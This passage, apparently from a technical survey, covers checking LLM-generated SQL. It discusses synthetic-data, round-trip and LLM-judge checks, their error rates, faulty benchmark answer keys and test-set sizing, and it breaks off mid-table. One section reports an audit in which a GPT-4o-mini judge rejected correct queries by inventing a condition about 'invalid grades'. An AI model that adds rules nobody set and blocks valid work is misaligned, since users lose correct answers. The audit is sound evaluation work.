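With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the whole system scored 63.23% on BIRD, and 61.80% without the back-translation step, a difference of about 22 questions. Removing the step lowered the score by 2.8 percentage points on the questions that BIRD grades as challenging and by 1.0 on the simple ones. Like Tian and Zhang's comparison, this one measures detection and repair together, so it gives no error rates for the check itself.

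### Running the query on invented data

In a synthetic-data check, a model invents a few rows for each table and works out what the answer to the question should be for those rows. The database then runs the generated query on the same rows, and the check accepts the query if the two answers agree.

Alrashed and colleagues give three reasons for inventing the data instead of using the company's own. A real database may be too large for a model to read, a random sample of it may contain no rows relevant to the question, and invented rows can include awkward cases such as zeros, duplicates and missing values. They also argue that writing a small table with a clear answer is much easier for a model than writing flawless SQL.

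Their check has two modes:

- In answer-first mode, the model picks a plausible answer, say 55,000, and then writes rows that make it true.
- In data-first mode, the model writes the rows first and then works out the answer from them.

Both modes work out the expected answer from the question and the schema, so an error in the SQL cannot affect it. Whether the check finds that error depends on the rows in the test database. The table below shows what happens when the query without the status filter runs on four invented databases. Each contains Ann and Ben, who are active, work in Sales and earn 60,000 and 50,000.

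| Extra row | Right answer | Result of the faulty query | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55,000 | 55,000 | accept |
| inactive, Engineering, 40,000 | 55,000 | 55,000 | accept |
| inactive, Sales, 55,000 | 55,000 | 55,000 | accept |
| inactive, Sales, 40,000 | 55,000 | 50,000 | reject |

If the table contains only active staff, the filter removes nothing and the faulty query passes. Adding an inactive engineer doesn't help, because the department filter already excludes that row. Adding an inactive salesperson who earns 55,000 leaves the average unchanged, as it did when Cal earned that salary, so only the last database exposes the error.

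Database researchers worked out what such rows need before language models could write SQL. *Data Generation for Testing and Grading SQL Queries* (Chandra, Chawda and colleagues, 2014) describes XData, a system for grading students' queries. XData starts from a correct query and considers small changes to it, such as a different comparison sign or a missing condition. For each kind of change, it generates data on which the original and altered queries return different results. To test a condition that compares two values, it creates one dataset in which they are equal, one in which the first is larger and one in which it is smaller. Together, these datasets expose a wrong comparison sign or a missing condition. The rows must also satisfy the query's other conditions, or the difference will not appear in the result.

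XData needs a correct query to start from, which a checker does not have. But the prompt for generating test data can still apply the same principle. It can specify that, for each stated condition, the data should include a row that fails only that condition and has values that would change the answer if the query wrongly included it. For the employees question, these rows would be an inactive person in Sales and an active person in another department, both with unusual salaries. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not yet guarantee coverage of such edge cases.

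Invented data can also make a correct query fail. Suppose the model fills the status column with "active" instead of "A". The correct query then returns an empty result instead of 55,000 and gets rejected. In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) measured this kind of mismatch by having models write test databases for BIRD questions and counting how many reference queries returned any rows. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the data in one pass, 69% did.

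A more careful procedure raised this to 82%. The model chose the relevant tables and columns and wrote the rows, and a critic then scored the data on criteria such as variety and valid links between tables. If the average score was below 8 out of 10, the model tried again, up to three times. In a sample of 500 questions, 84 reference queries still returned nothing. In 40 of these cases, the data lacked a table or column that the query needed. The other 44 involved values that did not match, such as "owner" in place of `OWNER`, although 17 of those came from ambiguous or inconsistent BIRD questions. Showing the model the evidence and a few stored values should prevent many of these mismatches.

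One-pass data also separated right queries from wrong ones poorly. Queries from five text-to-SQL systems matched the reference query's result 67–72% of the time on BIRD's own databases, but 81–85% of the time on data that GPT-4.1-mini wrote in one pass. Some of the extra matches may have been pairs of empty results. When the same model produced data through the careful procedure, the queries matched 66–73% of the time. Habibollah and Rafiei compare each query with a reference query, so their system is a benchmark tool, not a checker, but a synthetic-data check also needs data that separates right queries from wrong ones.

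The expected answer can also be wrong, for example because the model makes an arithmetic mistake. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed *TS-SQL*, an earlier method based on test data, because models that review their own SQL struggle with faults such as omitted conditions. As Tian and Zhang describe it, a model writes a Python script that does what the SQL should do, and the system runs the script on the test data to get the expected answer. The model no longer does the arithmetic, but it can misread the question when it writes the script, just as it can when it writes the SQL. When Tian and Zhang rebuilt the method with GPT-4o, it scored 57.4% on BIRD, compared with 52.2% for a plain prompt and 65.1% for PV-SQL.

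### Error rates of the three model-based checks

Alrashed and colleagues compared the direct, round-trip and synthetic-data checks on the same queries. They took questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on eight databases from the data-science site Kaggle. Because benchmarks supply only correct queries, the team got realistic errors by having a strong text-to-SQL system answer every question. They labelled each generated query by execution accuracy. About 17% of these queries were wrong on Spider, 41% on BIRD and 43% on KaggleDBQA. The test also included the reference queries, labelled "correct".

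Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, ran all three checks, each in a fresh call that did not include the reasoning behind the query. The table gives the false acceptance rate followed by the false rejection rate. The labels behind these rates are imperfect because some of the reference queries are wrong.

| Checker | All questions | BIRD | Spider | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.775 / 0.062 | 0.747 / 0.125 | 0.839 / 0.034 | 0.860 / 0.039 |
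| Round-trip | 0.658 / 0.158 | 0.636 / 0.245 | 0.712 / 0.108 | 0.632 / 0.351 |
| Synthetic-data | 0.595 / 0.169 | 0.567 / 0.286 | 0.661 / 0.117 | 0.509 / 0.247 |

The direct check accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong queries. The other two checks caught more of them but also rejected more than twice as many correct ones. In the earlier example of 100 queries, 30 of them wrong, the direct check would accept about 23 wrong queries and reject 4 correct ones. The synthetic-data check would accept 18 wrong queries and reject 12 correct ones.

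Part of this difference comes from how strict the checks are. For a checker that answers yes or no, the AUROC is one minus the average of the two error rates. On all questions together, it is 0.58 for the direct check, 0.59 for the round-trip check and 0.62 for the synthetic-data check. By this measure, the round-trip check separates right from wrong queries only slightly better than the direct check does, and mostly rejects more of both. On BIRD, the three values are 0.56, 0.56 and 0.57. On KaggleDBQA, the round-trip check rejected 37% of the wrong queries and 35% of the correct ones, which is close to rejecting at random.

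Strictness is still useful, since a yes-or-no direct check has no threshold to adjust. But these figures don't support the idea that translating the SQL back into a question makes errors much easier for a model to recognise.

Changes to the prompts had small effects. Adding worked examples made both new checks more lenient. The round-trip check's false acceptance rate rose from 0.658 to 0.715, while its false rejection rate fell from 0.158 to 0.127. For the synthetic-data check in answer-first mode, false acceptance barely changed, from 0.595 to 0.597, while false rejection fell from 0.169 to 0.154. Without examples, data-first mode had a false acceptance rate of 0.618 and a false rejection rate of 0.158. Answer-first mode did slightly better on false acceptance, even though a minimal table that makes 55,000 true could consist of Ann and Ben alone.

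### Combining checks that make different mistakes

A system can run several checks and accept a query only if all of them do, or accept it if any one of them does. Alrashed and colleagues report both:

| The system accepts a query if | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| direct and round-trip both accept | 0.603 | 0.167 |
| direct and synthetic-data both accept | 0.463 | 0.250 |
| round-trip and synthetic-data both accept | 0.402 | 0.305 |
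| all three accept | 0.364 | 0.326 |
| at least one of the three accepts | 0.914 | 0.012 |

Requiring a query to pass all three checks catches 64% of the wrong queries but also rejects a third of the correct ones. The combination has an AUROC of about 0.66, higher than any single check's, so it separates wrong queries from correct ones better as well as being stricter.

How much a second check adds depends on whether it fails on the same queries as the first. If two checks err independently, the chance that both accept a wrong query is the product of their false acceptance rates. For the round-trip and synthetic-data checks, that is 0.658 × 0.595 = 0.39, and the observed rate was 0.402. False rejections behave in the same way. A correct query survives only if both checks accept it, so the expected false rejection rate is

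$$1 - (1 - 0.158)(1 - 0.169) = 0.30,$$

and the observed rate was 0.305.

This result is better than the previous section's concern about SQLens's signals would suggest. One model runs both checks here too, but it does different work in each, so a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the other more likely. A round-trip check misses a fault when the translation obscures it, and a synthetic-data check misses a fault when the invented rows don't reveal it.

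The direct and round-trip checks overlap more. If they were independent, their joint false acceptance rate would be 0.51, but the observed rate was 0.603. Both checks rely on a model reading the text of the SQL, which may be why they miss some of the same errors. The direct and synthetic-data checks look nearly independent (0.46 expected, 0.463 observed), but this result is less certain because the published figures are not fully consistent. For any two checks, the rate at which both accept plus the rate at which either accepts should equal the sum of their separate rates. The figures are off by about 6 percentage points for direct and synthetic-data, about 5 for direct and round-trip, and only 1 for round-trip and synthetic-data, so the evidence of independence is strongest for that last pair.

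The extra checks cost time and money:

| Checker | Model calls | Average time | Tokens without worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 8 seconds | 1,288 |
| Round-trip | 2 | 41 seconds | 9,839 |
| Synthetic-data | 2 | 51 seconds | 16,949 |

Running all three checks uses about 28,000 tokens per query, 22 times as many as the direct check alone. The round-trip and synthetic-data checks together take more than 90 seconds when run in sequence, which is a long wait for a simple question. Running them in parallel would cut the wait to that of the slower check but would not save tokens. Rules add very little time by comparison. PV-SQL takes 3.4 seconds per question, and its checks and repairs account for only 0.3 seconds of that, so it makes sense to run rules before any model-based check.

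### Typical misses and false alarms

Alrashed and colleagues read 40 queries by hand, ten for each combination of correctness (right or wrong) and verdict (accepted or rejected). The verdicts came from the version that accepts a query only if it passes both the round-trip check and the synthetic-data check.

Many of the wrong queries that passed had a looser condition than the question, such as `OR` instead of `AND`. In the employees example, `WHERE department = 'Sales' OR status = 'A'` returns 55,000 when the invented table holds only Ann and Ben, so the query passes the synthetic-data check. The back-translation should contain the words "in Sales or active", and the critic has to detect that "or" has replaced "and".

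Other accepted queries returned the wrong columns. For instance, someone who asks to see lap times gets a list filtered by lap time that doesn't show the times. An evidence-violation check would catch this only if it listed the requested output as a condition, as "average salary" was in the employees example. Missing joins were also common among the accepted queries.

The correct queries that the checks rejected often reached the answer in an unusual way, such as using `MAX` instead of sorting the rows and keeping the first. Others added harmless precautions that the question didn't ask for. For example, adding `salary IS NOT NULL` to the correct employees query doesn't change the result, because `AVG` skips empty values. But a back-translation would include "employees with a recorded salary", and a strict critic could treat that as an extra condition.

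Some false rejections in the synthetic-data check came from the test itself. In one case, the model had entered −1 for superheroes of unknown height, which distorted the average the query calculated. In others, the expected answer and the query's result differed only by an extra column. A comparison that ignores extra columns would remove those rejections, but it would also accept queries that return more than the user asked for.

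## Measuring a checker when the answer key has errors

The error rates of the three model-based checks come from one generator and three public benchmarks, so they may not hold for another company's database. A team can measure its own checker with a few hundred queries that someone has labelled right or wrong. Labelling them accurately is the hard part, because many reference queries in public benchmarks are faulty.

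### Three sets of test queries

A good test has three sets of queries, each stored with its question, evidence and schema:

| Set | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | the generator in use, confirmed by a person | false rejection rate |
| Real mistakes | wrong queries from the same generator | false acceptance rate |
| Deleted conditions | correct queries with one stated condition removed | share of missing conditions that the checker overlooks |

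The correct queries used to test the checker should come from the generator, because a checker may reject valid SQL that looks unusual, and a benchmark's human-written queries are unusual in different ways. The generator's real mistakes are what Alrashed and colleagues call "near misses", plausible queries with a subtle flaw. Random wrong SQL is easy to produce but easy for a checker to reject. The team needs to collect new mistakes whenever it changes the generator, since a better model may make subtler ones.

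A short script can produce the deleted-condition set, for example by removing `AND status = 'A'` from the correct employees query. The cause of each error is then known, unlike in the SQLens results. Each deleted condition must be one that could change the answer. If the table could only hold active staff, the query would still be right without the status condition.

Deleted conditions are probably easier to detect than real mistakes. Everything else in the query is correct, so the gap stands out, whereas the Jesenik query had two wrong values and a bad `JOIN`. The deletions also remove only conditions that the generator had written correctly. In real use, a generator tends to omit a condition when the wording is unclear or the evidence is confusing, and a checker built on a similar model may misread the same text. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that the checker will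 work in practice, but a low score is a good reason to fix the prompt before collecting anything else.

Venkat and Anjali (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, which audits a commercial system's confidence score. They plant a fault in a right answer to see whether the matching check catches it, and they separately measure how well the score predicts whether real answers are correct. They also chose a revised scoring rule using BIRD and fixed its code and thresholds before collecting any answers on Spider. The same precaution applies to a checking prompt, because a prompt tuned on the test queries will look better than it is.

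### How many queries are enough

Suppose a checker accepts 20 of 100 wrong queries. For an observed rate *p* on *n* queries, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 0.08,$$

so the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Halving the margin takes four times as many wrong queries. A generator that is wrong 30% of the time needs about 330 questions to produce 100 mistakes, and one that is wrong 10% of the time needs about 1,000.

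The formula breaks down when the checker misses nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still produce no misses at least 5% of the time. For 60 queries, solving

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05$$

gives *p* ≈ 0.049. A perfect score on 60 wrong queries is therefore compatible with a false acceptance rate of nearly 5%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of queries, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong queries without a miss.

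These calculations assume that the queries are independent, but Spider often pairs several paraphrased questions with the same SQL. A test set with many paraphrases contains less information than one with the same number of independent queries. In *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026) rechecked 16 Spider questions that an earlier study had marked as faulty and found only 11 distinct queries among them.

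The same audit shows that the definition of an error can matter more than the sample size. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge Spider's reference queries, then reviewed a random sample of 212 that both models had marked incorrect. They confirmed 130 as incorrect, or 61%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 68%. Another 59 had lesser faults, such as a missing `DISTINCT`. If those count as errors too, the share rises to 89%, far outside the interval.

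### How a faulty answer key changes the rates

Take the earlier checker, which accepts 40% of wrong queries and rejects 10% of right ones, and test it on 70 right and 30 wrong queries. Suppose the answer key marks 10 of the right queries as wrong and 5 of the wrong ones as correct. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, the expected counts are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
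|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correct (60 right, 5 wrong) | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| Marked wrong (25 wrong, 10 right) | 19 | 16 | 35 |

The measured false acceptance rate is 19 out of 35, or 54%, and the measured false rejection rate is 9 out of 65, or 14%. Even a perfect checker would appear to accept 29% of wrong queries and reject 8% of correct ones.

Errors in the answer key can also inflate a checker's measured accuracy. If the reference query and the generated query both lack the status filter, their results match and the generated query is labeled correct. A checker that overlooks the missing filter is then scored as right for accepting the query.

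Models can repeat mistakes in the answer key. In *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a Spider question that asks how many flights each aircraft has completed. The reference query uses a plain `JOIN`, which drops every aircraft with no flights, instead of a `LEFT JOIN`, which would keep it with a count of zero. They found more than 150 similar errors in Spider's training data. Three leading models that learned from this data repeated the error on all ten similar questions the team tried.

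Errors in an answer key can also change rankings. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. A comparison of two checkers could be just as misleading if their scores are close.

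Correcting the answer key can raise or lower scores. In Jin and Zhu's test, 12 of the 16 systems scored higher, but all six models that Yang and colleagues re-evaluated scored lower, one falling from 83.7% to 61.8% on Spider. One likely reason for the difference is that Jin and Zhu also rewrote unclear questions and evidence before running the systems again, which made the task easier. Another likely reason is that the six models in the older study had learned from flawed examples.

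### An audit of rejected reference queries

Alrashed and colleagues had labelled every reference query as correct, so each one that a check rejected counted as a false rejection. They then examined some of the reference queries that their synthetic-data check had rejected. They drew 15 at random from each of six groups, defined by the benchmark and by what the check had done with the generated query for the same question:

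| Verdict of the check | Reference queries | Examined | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejected the reference query, accepted the generated one | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 |
| Total | 1,067 | 90 | 63 |

In one faulty item, the question is which county had the most recorded burns in 2000, but the reference query omits `year = 2000`. This is the same kind of error as the missing status filter. A checker that rejects the query for this reason is correct, but the benchmark counts the rejection as a mistake. Another reference query should total the acres burned in North Carolina but filters on `State = 'NY'`.

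Of the 63, the published percentages work out to 42 wrong queries, 19 ambiguous questions, and 2 queries that return unrequested columns. One of the ambiguous questions is about the "most popular" state for distributing commodities, which could mean the state with the most records or the one with the largest volume.

Scaled up to all 1,067 rejections, the sample implies about 674 faulty items, with a 99% interval of 359 to 910. Alrashed and colleagues used this estimate to correct the error rates of the synthetic-data check:

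| | Original labels | Corrected estimate | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 0.595 | 0.412 | 0.325–0.498 |
| False rejection rate | 0.169 | 0.042 | 0.018–0.086 |

Given 70 correct and 30 wrong queries, the check would now accept about 12 of the wrong ones instead of 18 and reject about 3 of the correct ones instead of 12. Its AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.77.

The corrected rates are probably somewhat too favourable. A rejection counts as justified when the question is ambiguous, even if the reference query is a reasonable answer to it. Without the ambiguous questions, the estimate of faulty items falls from 674 to about 470, and the false rejection rate would be higher. The audit also covered only reference queries that the check had rejected, so it missed any false acceptances of faulty reference queries.

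Alrashed and colleagues did not correct the rates for the direct and round-trip checks. Those rates would probably improve too, so comparing the corrected 0.412 with the direct check's uncorrected 0.775 would be unfair.

### How many reference queries are wrong

Yang and colleagues built SQLDriller, a tool to find faulty reference queries. It generates several candidate queries for a question and searches for small databases where they return different results. A model then works out the answer on each database from the question alone. If another candidate matches the model's answers more often than the reference query does, SQLDriller flags the reference query as probably wrong. Four senior students then reviewed every question in Spider's test set and BIRD's development set, the part of BIRD that most researchers use for testing.

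Three audits from 2026 also cover BIRD's development set or part of it. Jin and Zhu used a model that can run its own queries on the database, followed by expert review. *MCI-SQL* describes a manual revision that corrected 412 questions. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

| Audit | Questions examined | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 500 from Spider's training set | 36.6% |
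| Yang and colleagues | 500 from BIRD's training set | 54.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | all 2,147 in Spider's test set | 37.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | all 1,534 in BIRD's development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD's development set | 52.8% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD's development set | 26.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 from BIRD's development set | 34% |

Zhou and colleagues also built an automatic detector and used it to estimate error rates of about 37% in BIRD's development set and 27% in Spider's. The lowest figure they cite for BIRD is 6.9%, from Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in method and in what counts as an error. Jin and Zhu, for example, count ambiguous questions as errors, and 78 of the 263 items they found faulty have ambiguous questions. A stricter audit may also count queries that work on the current data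 but would fail on later data.

BIRD's maintainers published a revised development set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample remained unchanged.

These audits help to estimate how many faulty items the synthetic-data check accepted, which Alrashed and colleagues could not see. Their sample implies that the check rejected about 349 faulty items in BIRD. If 37% of BIRD's 1,534 items are faulty, or about 570, the check accepted roughly 220 of them (39%), close to the corrected false acceptance rate of 41%. If half are faulty, as Yang and colleagues found, the check accepted about 55% of the faulty items. This comparison is rough because the studies define faults differently.

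A checker could find only some of these faults by reading. In Jin and Zhu's audit, 77 of the 263 faulty items had an error visible from the question, the evidence and the SQL, such as a missing filter or a wrong comparison sign. In 152 items, detecting an error required knowledge of the database. For instance, some queries about schools also included school districts because the annotators had marked the column that separates the two as not useful.

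### Errors in the evidence

An evidence-violation check relies on the evidence being correct. *SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) found that 148 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set had no evidence and another 105 had faulty evidence. For a question about cards with a restricted status, the evidence gives `status = 'restricted'`, but the value should be `'Restricted'`, with a capital letter. A query that copies the evidence passes the check but fails to find the cards, and the check may reject a query with the correct value because it contradicts the evidence.

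Other evidence includes unnecessary definitions. For a question about double bonds in a molecule, the evidence defines the codes for 15 chemical elements as well as the code for a double bond. The short Python rule in the previous section would require all of those codes in the SQL and reject a correct query.

When Yun and Lee corrected the 105 faulty texts, the accuracy of four versions of the CodeS model on those questions rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. Jin and Zhu also had to correct the evidence for 17 of their 100 questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that experts corrected 18.2% of the evidence texts, 26.2% of the questions and 52.1% of the SQL queries in BIRD's training data. A language model reviewing the same kind of data found only 24.5% of the errors.

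A test set for an evidence-violation check should therefore have two labels per query, one for whether the SQL follows the evidence as written and one for whether it answers the question correctly. Scoring the check against the first label is the fair test, while scoring it against the second shows how much it helps users. If the two labels often disagree, the evidence needs correcting.

### Better labels with a reference query

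Comparing a generated query's results with the reference query's results is a poor way to label answers as correct or incorrect, for several reasons besides faulty reference queries. Venkat and Anjali point out that an answer can fail the comparison because it gives names instead of ID numbers, or 0.83 instead of 83%. That comparison counted only 54.2% of their system's answers on BIRD as correct.

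One alternative is to have a model decide, with the reference query in view. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, give the model the question, the evidence, the schema and both queries. The rest of the prompt depends on whether the two results match:

- If they match, the model looks for signs of coincidence, such as a missing filter or mishandled empty values. The prompt leaves out the results, because seeing identical results made the model more likely to accept a wrong query.
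- If they differ, the prompt includes both results, and the model looks for an innocent explanation, such as a different column order, an ambiguous question or a faulty reference query.

Kim and colleagues compared execution accuracy with expert judgment on 200 generated queries from BIRD, half of which matched the reference result. Three SQL experts judged each query and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rejected 21 of the 100 matching queries and accepted 17 of the 100 that did not match, so execution accuracy agreed with them on 81% of the queries.

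Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling the observed agreement *pₒ* against the agreement *pₑ* expected from chance:

$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Chance agreement here is about 50%, so execution accuracy has a kappa of (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 62 out of 100. FLEX, with GPT-4o as the judge, agreed with the experts on 93.5% of the queries and had a kappa of 87.04. It judged 1,534 BIRD queries in less than 20 minutes for about $6.

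Without the reference query and its result, which a live checker would not have, FLEX's kappa fell to 29.36, and it agreed with the experts on only 64% of the queries. FLEX can label a test set, but its score of 87 does not measure how well the same model would perform as a live checker.

Using similar models as labeller and checker is also risky, because they may make the same mistakes. Venkat and Anjali used GPT-5.4 to label answers and found that adding a GPT-5.1 judge to the confidence score improved the ranking of those answers. The improvement was smaller when they labelled the answers by matching results instead. A tendency for related models to agree could explain the difference, but so could noise in the matching labels.

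The other method, SpotIt+, is a newer version of the tool Klopfenstein and colleagues used to search for small databases that expose coincidental matches. The original could find databases that would never exist, such as one with districts named "2147483648". SpotIt+ first learns rules from the benchmark's data, such as the range of each numeric column and the allowed values of each categorical one. A language model then removes or loosens the rules that only reflect the sample.

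Loosening a rule exposed an error in the reference query for a BIRD question about districts where the average income is more than 8,000 but at most 9,000. The generated query uses `> 8000`, as the question requires, while the reference query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which includes 8,000. The lowest income in the benchmark's data is 8,110, so both queries return the same result there. A rule that no income can be below 8,110 would have hidden the difference. With a looser rule, SpotIt+ found a realistic database with an income of exactly 8,000, on which the two queries return different results.

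These rules raised the measured accuracy of the system with the highest official score from 60.10% to 63.43%, but the system dropped from first place to second. The search took an average of 0.9 seconds per query, though the underlying program could not handle 3% to 7% of the query pairs.

In the income example, the faulty query is the reference. SpotIt+ still needs a reference query to run, so like FLEX it can label a test set but cannot check live answers. Its advantage for labelling is that it gives reviewers a concrete case to decide, such as whether a district with an income of exactly 8,000 belongs in the answer.

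A team can combine the two methods by running SpotIt+ on queries whose results match the reference and a FLEX-style judge on the rest. A person can then settle every case where a method's verdict differs from the original label. That person should also review a random sample of the remaining cases, since a model reviewer can miss most of the faults. This work is manageable for a few hundred queries. Kim and colleagues' volunteers needed about two hours for 200, and the students who reviewed all of BIRD's development set spent 80 hours, or about three minutes per question.

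## How well model judges tell right SQL from wrong

A model judge is the language model that does a direct check. Published results for judges vary widely, even for a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 14% of the wrong queries in NL2SQL-BUGs, but between 57% and 92% of those in SQLens's self-check. Results depend on the judge model, the model that wrote the queries and the contents of the prompt.

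Richardson's study, from July 2026, helps separate these causes because it runs many checkers on the same queries. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, with the schema and evidence in its prompt. For each question, Richardson scored the query the model wrote most often, and 45.1% of these matched the reference result.

| Checker | AUROC |
|---|---|
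| Query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Similarity of the question to the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| Agreement among the eight samples' results | 0.613 |
| Agreement among their structures | 0.619 |
| Probability that GPT-4o-mini gave its own query | 0.669 |
| Agreement among their exact texts | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
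| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

### Why agreement among samples falls short

Agreement is the share of the eight samples that fall into the largest matching group. High agreement is meant to indicate a correct query, but a model can also repeat a mistake. If GPT-4o-mini overlooks the word "active" in the employees question every time, all eight queries lack the status filter, and the wrong query gets the highest possible score. A correct query for another question may rank below it, with a score of only 5 out of 8, because the model sometimes writes `BETWEEN 1 AND 5` and sometimes writes two comparisons.

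Agreement among GPT-4o-mini's samples is worse at telling right SQL from wrong on questions that look easy. On the 575 questions whose reference queries have no arithmetic, subquery (a query nested inside another), `CASE` or `GROUP BY`, agreement had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.755 for GPT-4o as judge. On the other 225, the figures were 0.690 and 0.763. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.804 on questions that need a subquery, because GPT-4o-mini's samples differ when it struggles to write one.

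A judge compares the SQL with the question, so it can catch a mistake that all the generated queries share. In this test, agreement among the queries added nothing to a good judge. Combining it with GPT-4o's score gave an AUROC of 0.754, slightly below GPT-4o alone.

### Choosing the judge

GPT-4o-mini, judging its own queries, had a small advantage over text agreement (0.049, 95% interval 0.004 to 0.090). The two stronger judges had about twice that advantage.

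Richardson also had GPT-4o-mini judge queries by a better generator, GPT-4.1-mini, which got 52.2% of the questions right. The judge's AUROC fell to 0.677, compared with 0.641 for agreement. Richardson argues that a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes, and so advises using a judge at least as strong as the generator. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak, because the judge's advantage over agreement shrank by only about 0.01. On 490 Spider questions, GPT-4o again clearly beat agreement (0.712 against 0.618), while GPT-4o-mini's lead was too small to rule out chance.

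The largest single improvement came from adding a judge from another provider. GPT-4o's and Claude's scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so the two judges often gave low scores to different queries. Combining their scores raised the AUROC by 0.052 over GPT-4o alone, with an interval of 0.032 to 0.073. Richardson doesn't report results for a comparable pair of judges from one provider, so some of the gain may come from adding any second judge. The two judges also produced their scores in different ways, which could make them look more independent than they are.

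A second judge can also make things worse. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a judge that screens generated queries on a telecom company's customer table. They labelled 234 queries by hand and measured each judge's agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, here out of 100:

| Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 |
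| GPT-5.4-mini | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, reject if both reject | 57 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, reject if either rejects | 7 |
| Majority of GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7 | 73 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them. When disagreements are this one-sided, the weaker judge adds only noise. Before adding a new judge, a team can label a few dozen queries on which it and the existing judge disagree, and add it only if each judge is right on a fair share of them.

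A majority vote of three good judges from three companies barely beat the best of them alone, a much smaller gain than Richardson's. Richardson combined graded scores, which preserve how sure each judge is, while a vote discards that information. The difference in databases may matter too. Qwen3.6-27B, which the company runs on its own hardware, costs about $0.10 per 1,000 checks, compared with $30 for Claude Opus 4.7, and their accuracy in the test was too close to tell apart.

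### What to show the judge

Richardson tested one judge with parts of its input removed. With only the question and the SQL, its AUROC was 0.692. Adding the schema made almost no difference (0.688), and adding the evidence raised it to 0.724. Richardson doesn't name the judge in this test, but 0.724 is GPT-4o-mini's score with the full input. The result fits the employees example, where only the evidence explains the code A.

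The schema mattered far more in the telecom audit than in the BIRD test. When Liu, Wu and Fang removed it from GPT-5.4-mini's prompt, kappa fell by 20 points. Their table stores true and false as text and data usage in bytes, so a query for gigabytes has to divide by a billion. BIRD's evidence often supplies facts of this kind, which may be why the judge needed the evidence there but gained little from the schema.

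Showing the judge a query's results can lead it to reject correct SQL. The company's original judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the first ten rows of each result. One column holds the codes A to E and z, all valid. The judge apparently treated only A to D as valid grades, and it rejected queries for "including invalid grades" although no question excluded those codes. The audit attributes about two-thirds of the judge's 148 false alarms to this invented condition.

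Liu, Wu and Fang then tried four changes to the prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Correct queries rejected | Wrong queries accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 4 |
| No result rows | 7% | 60% | 37 |
| Written definition of an error, forbidding invented ones | 11% | 58% | 33 |
| Reason step by step first | 4% | 71% | 32 |
| Object only if the SQL violates a constraint stated in the question | 7% | 74% | 23 |

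The last prompt is the closest published test of the quotation rule recommended earlier for evidence-violation checks. It stopped nearly all the objections to "invalid grades", but the judge then accepted three-quarters of the wrong queries. The rule limits false alarms but doesn't help a weak model notice real faults. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4-mini rejected 5% of the correct queries and accepted 36% of the wrong ones, so changing the model helped more than any rewording of the prompt.

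These figures make the original judge look worse than it is, because the team drew the 234 queries mainly from those the judge had rejected. On 200 queries drawn at random, its kappa was 42. Only 42 of the 234 queries are wrong, so each false acceptance rate could also be off by about 15 percentage points.

### Error rates on NL2SQL-BUGs

NL2SQL-BUGs (Liu and colleagues, March 2025) tests judges on 1,019 correct and 999 incorrect queries for BIRD questions. Two PhD students first removed the faulty reference queries from BIRD's development set. Three text-to-SQL systems (RESDSQL, CodeS and CHESS) then generated the queries, and the team removed duplicates across systems. The two students independently sorted the errors into types, with a kappa of 78, and consulted a third expert where they disagreed.

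Six models judged whether each query was correct:

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 14.7% | 31.5% |
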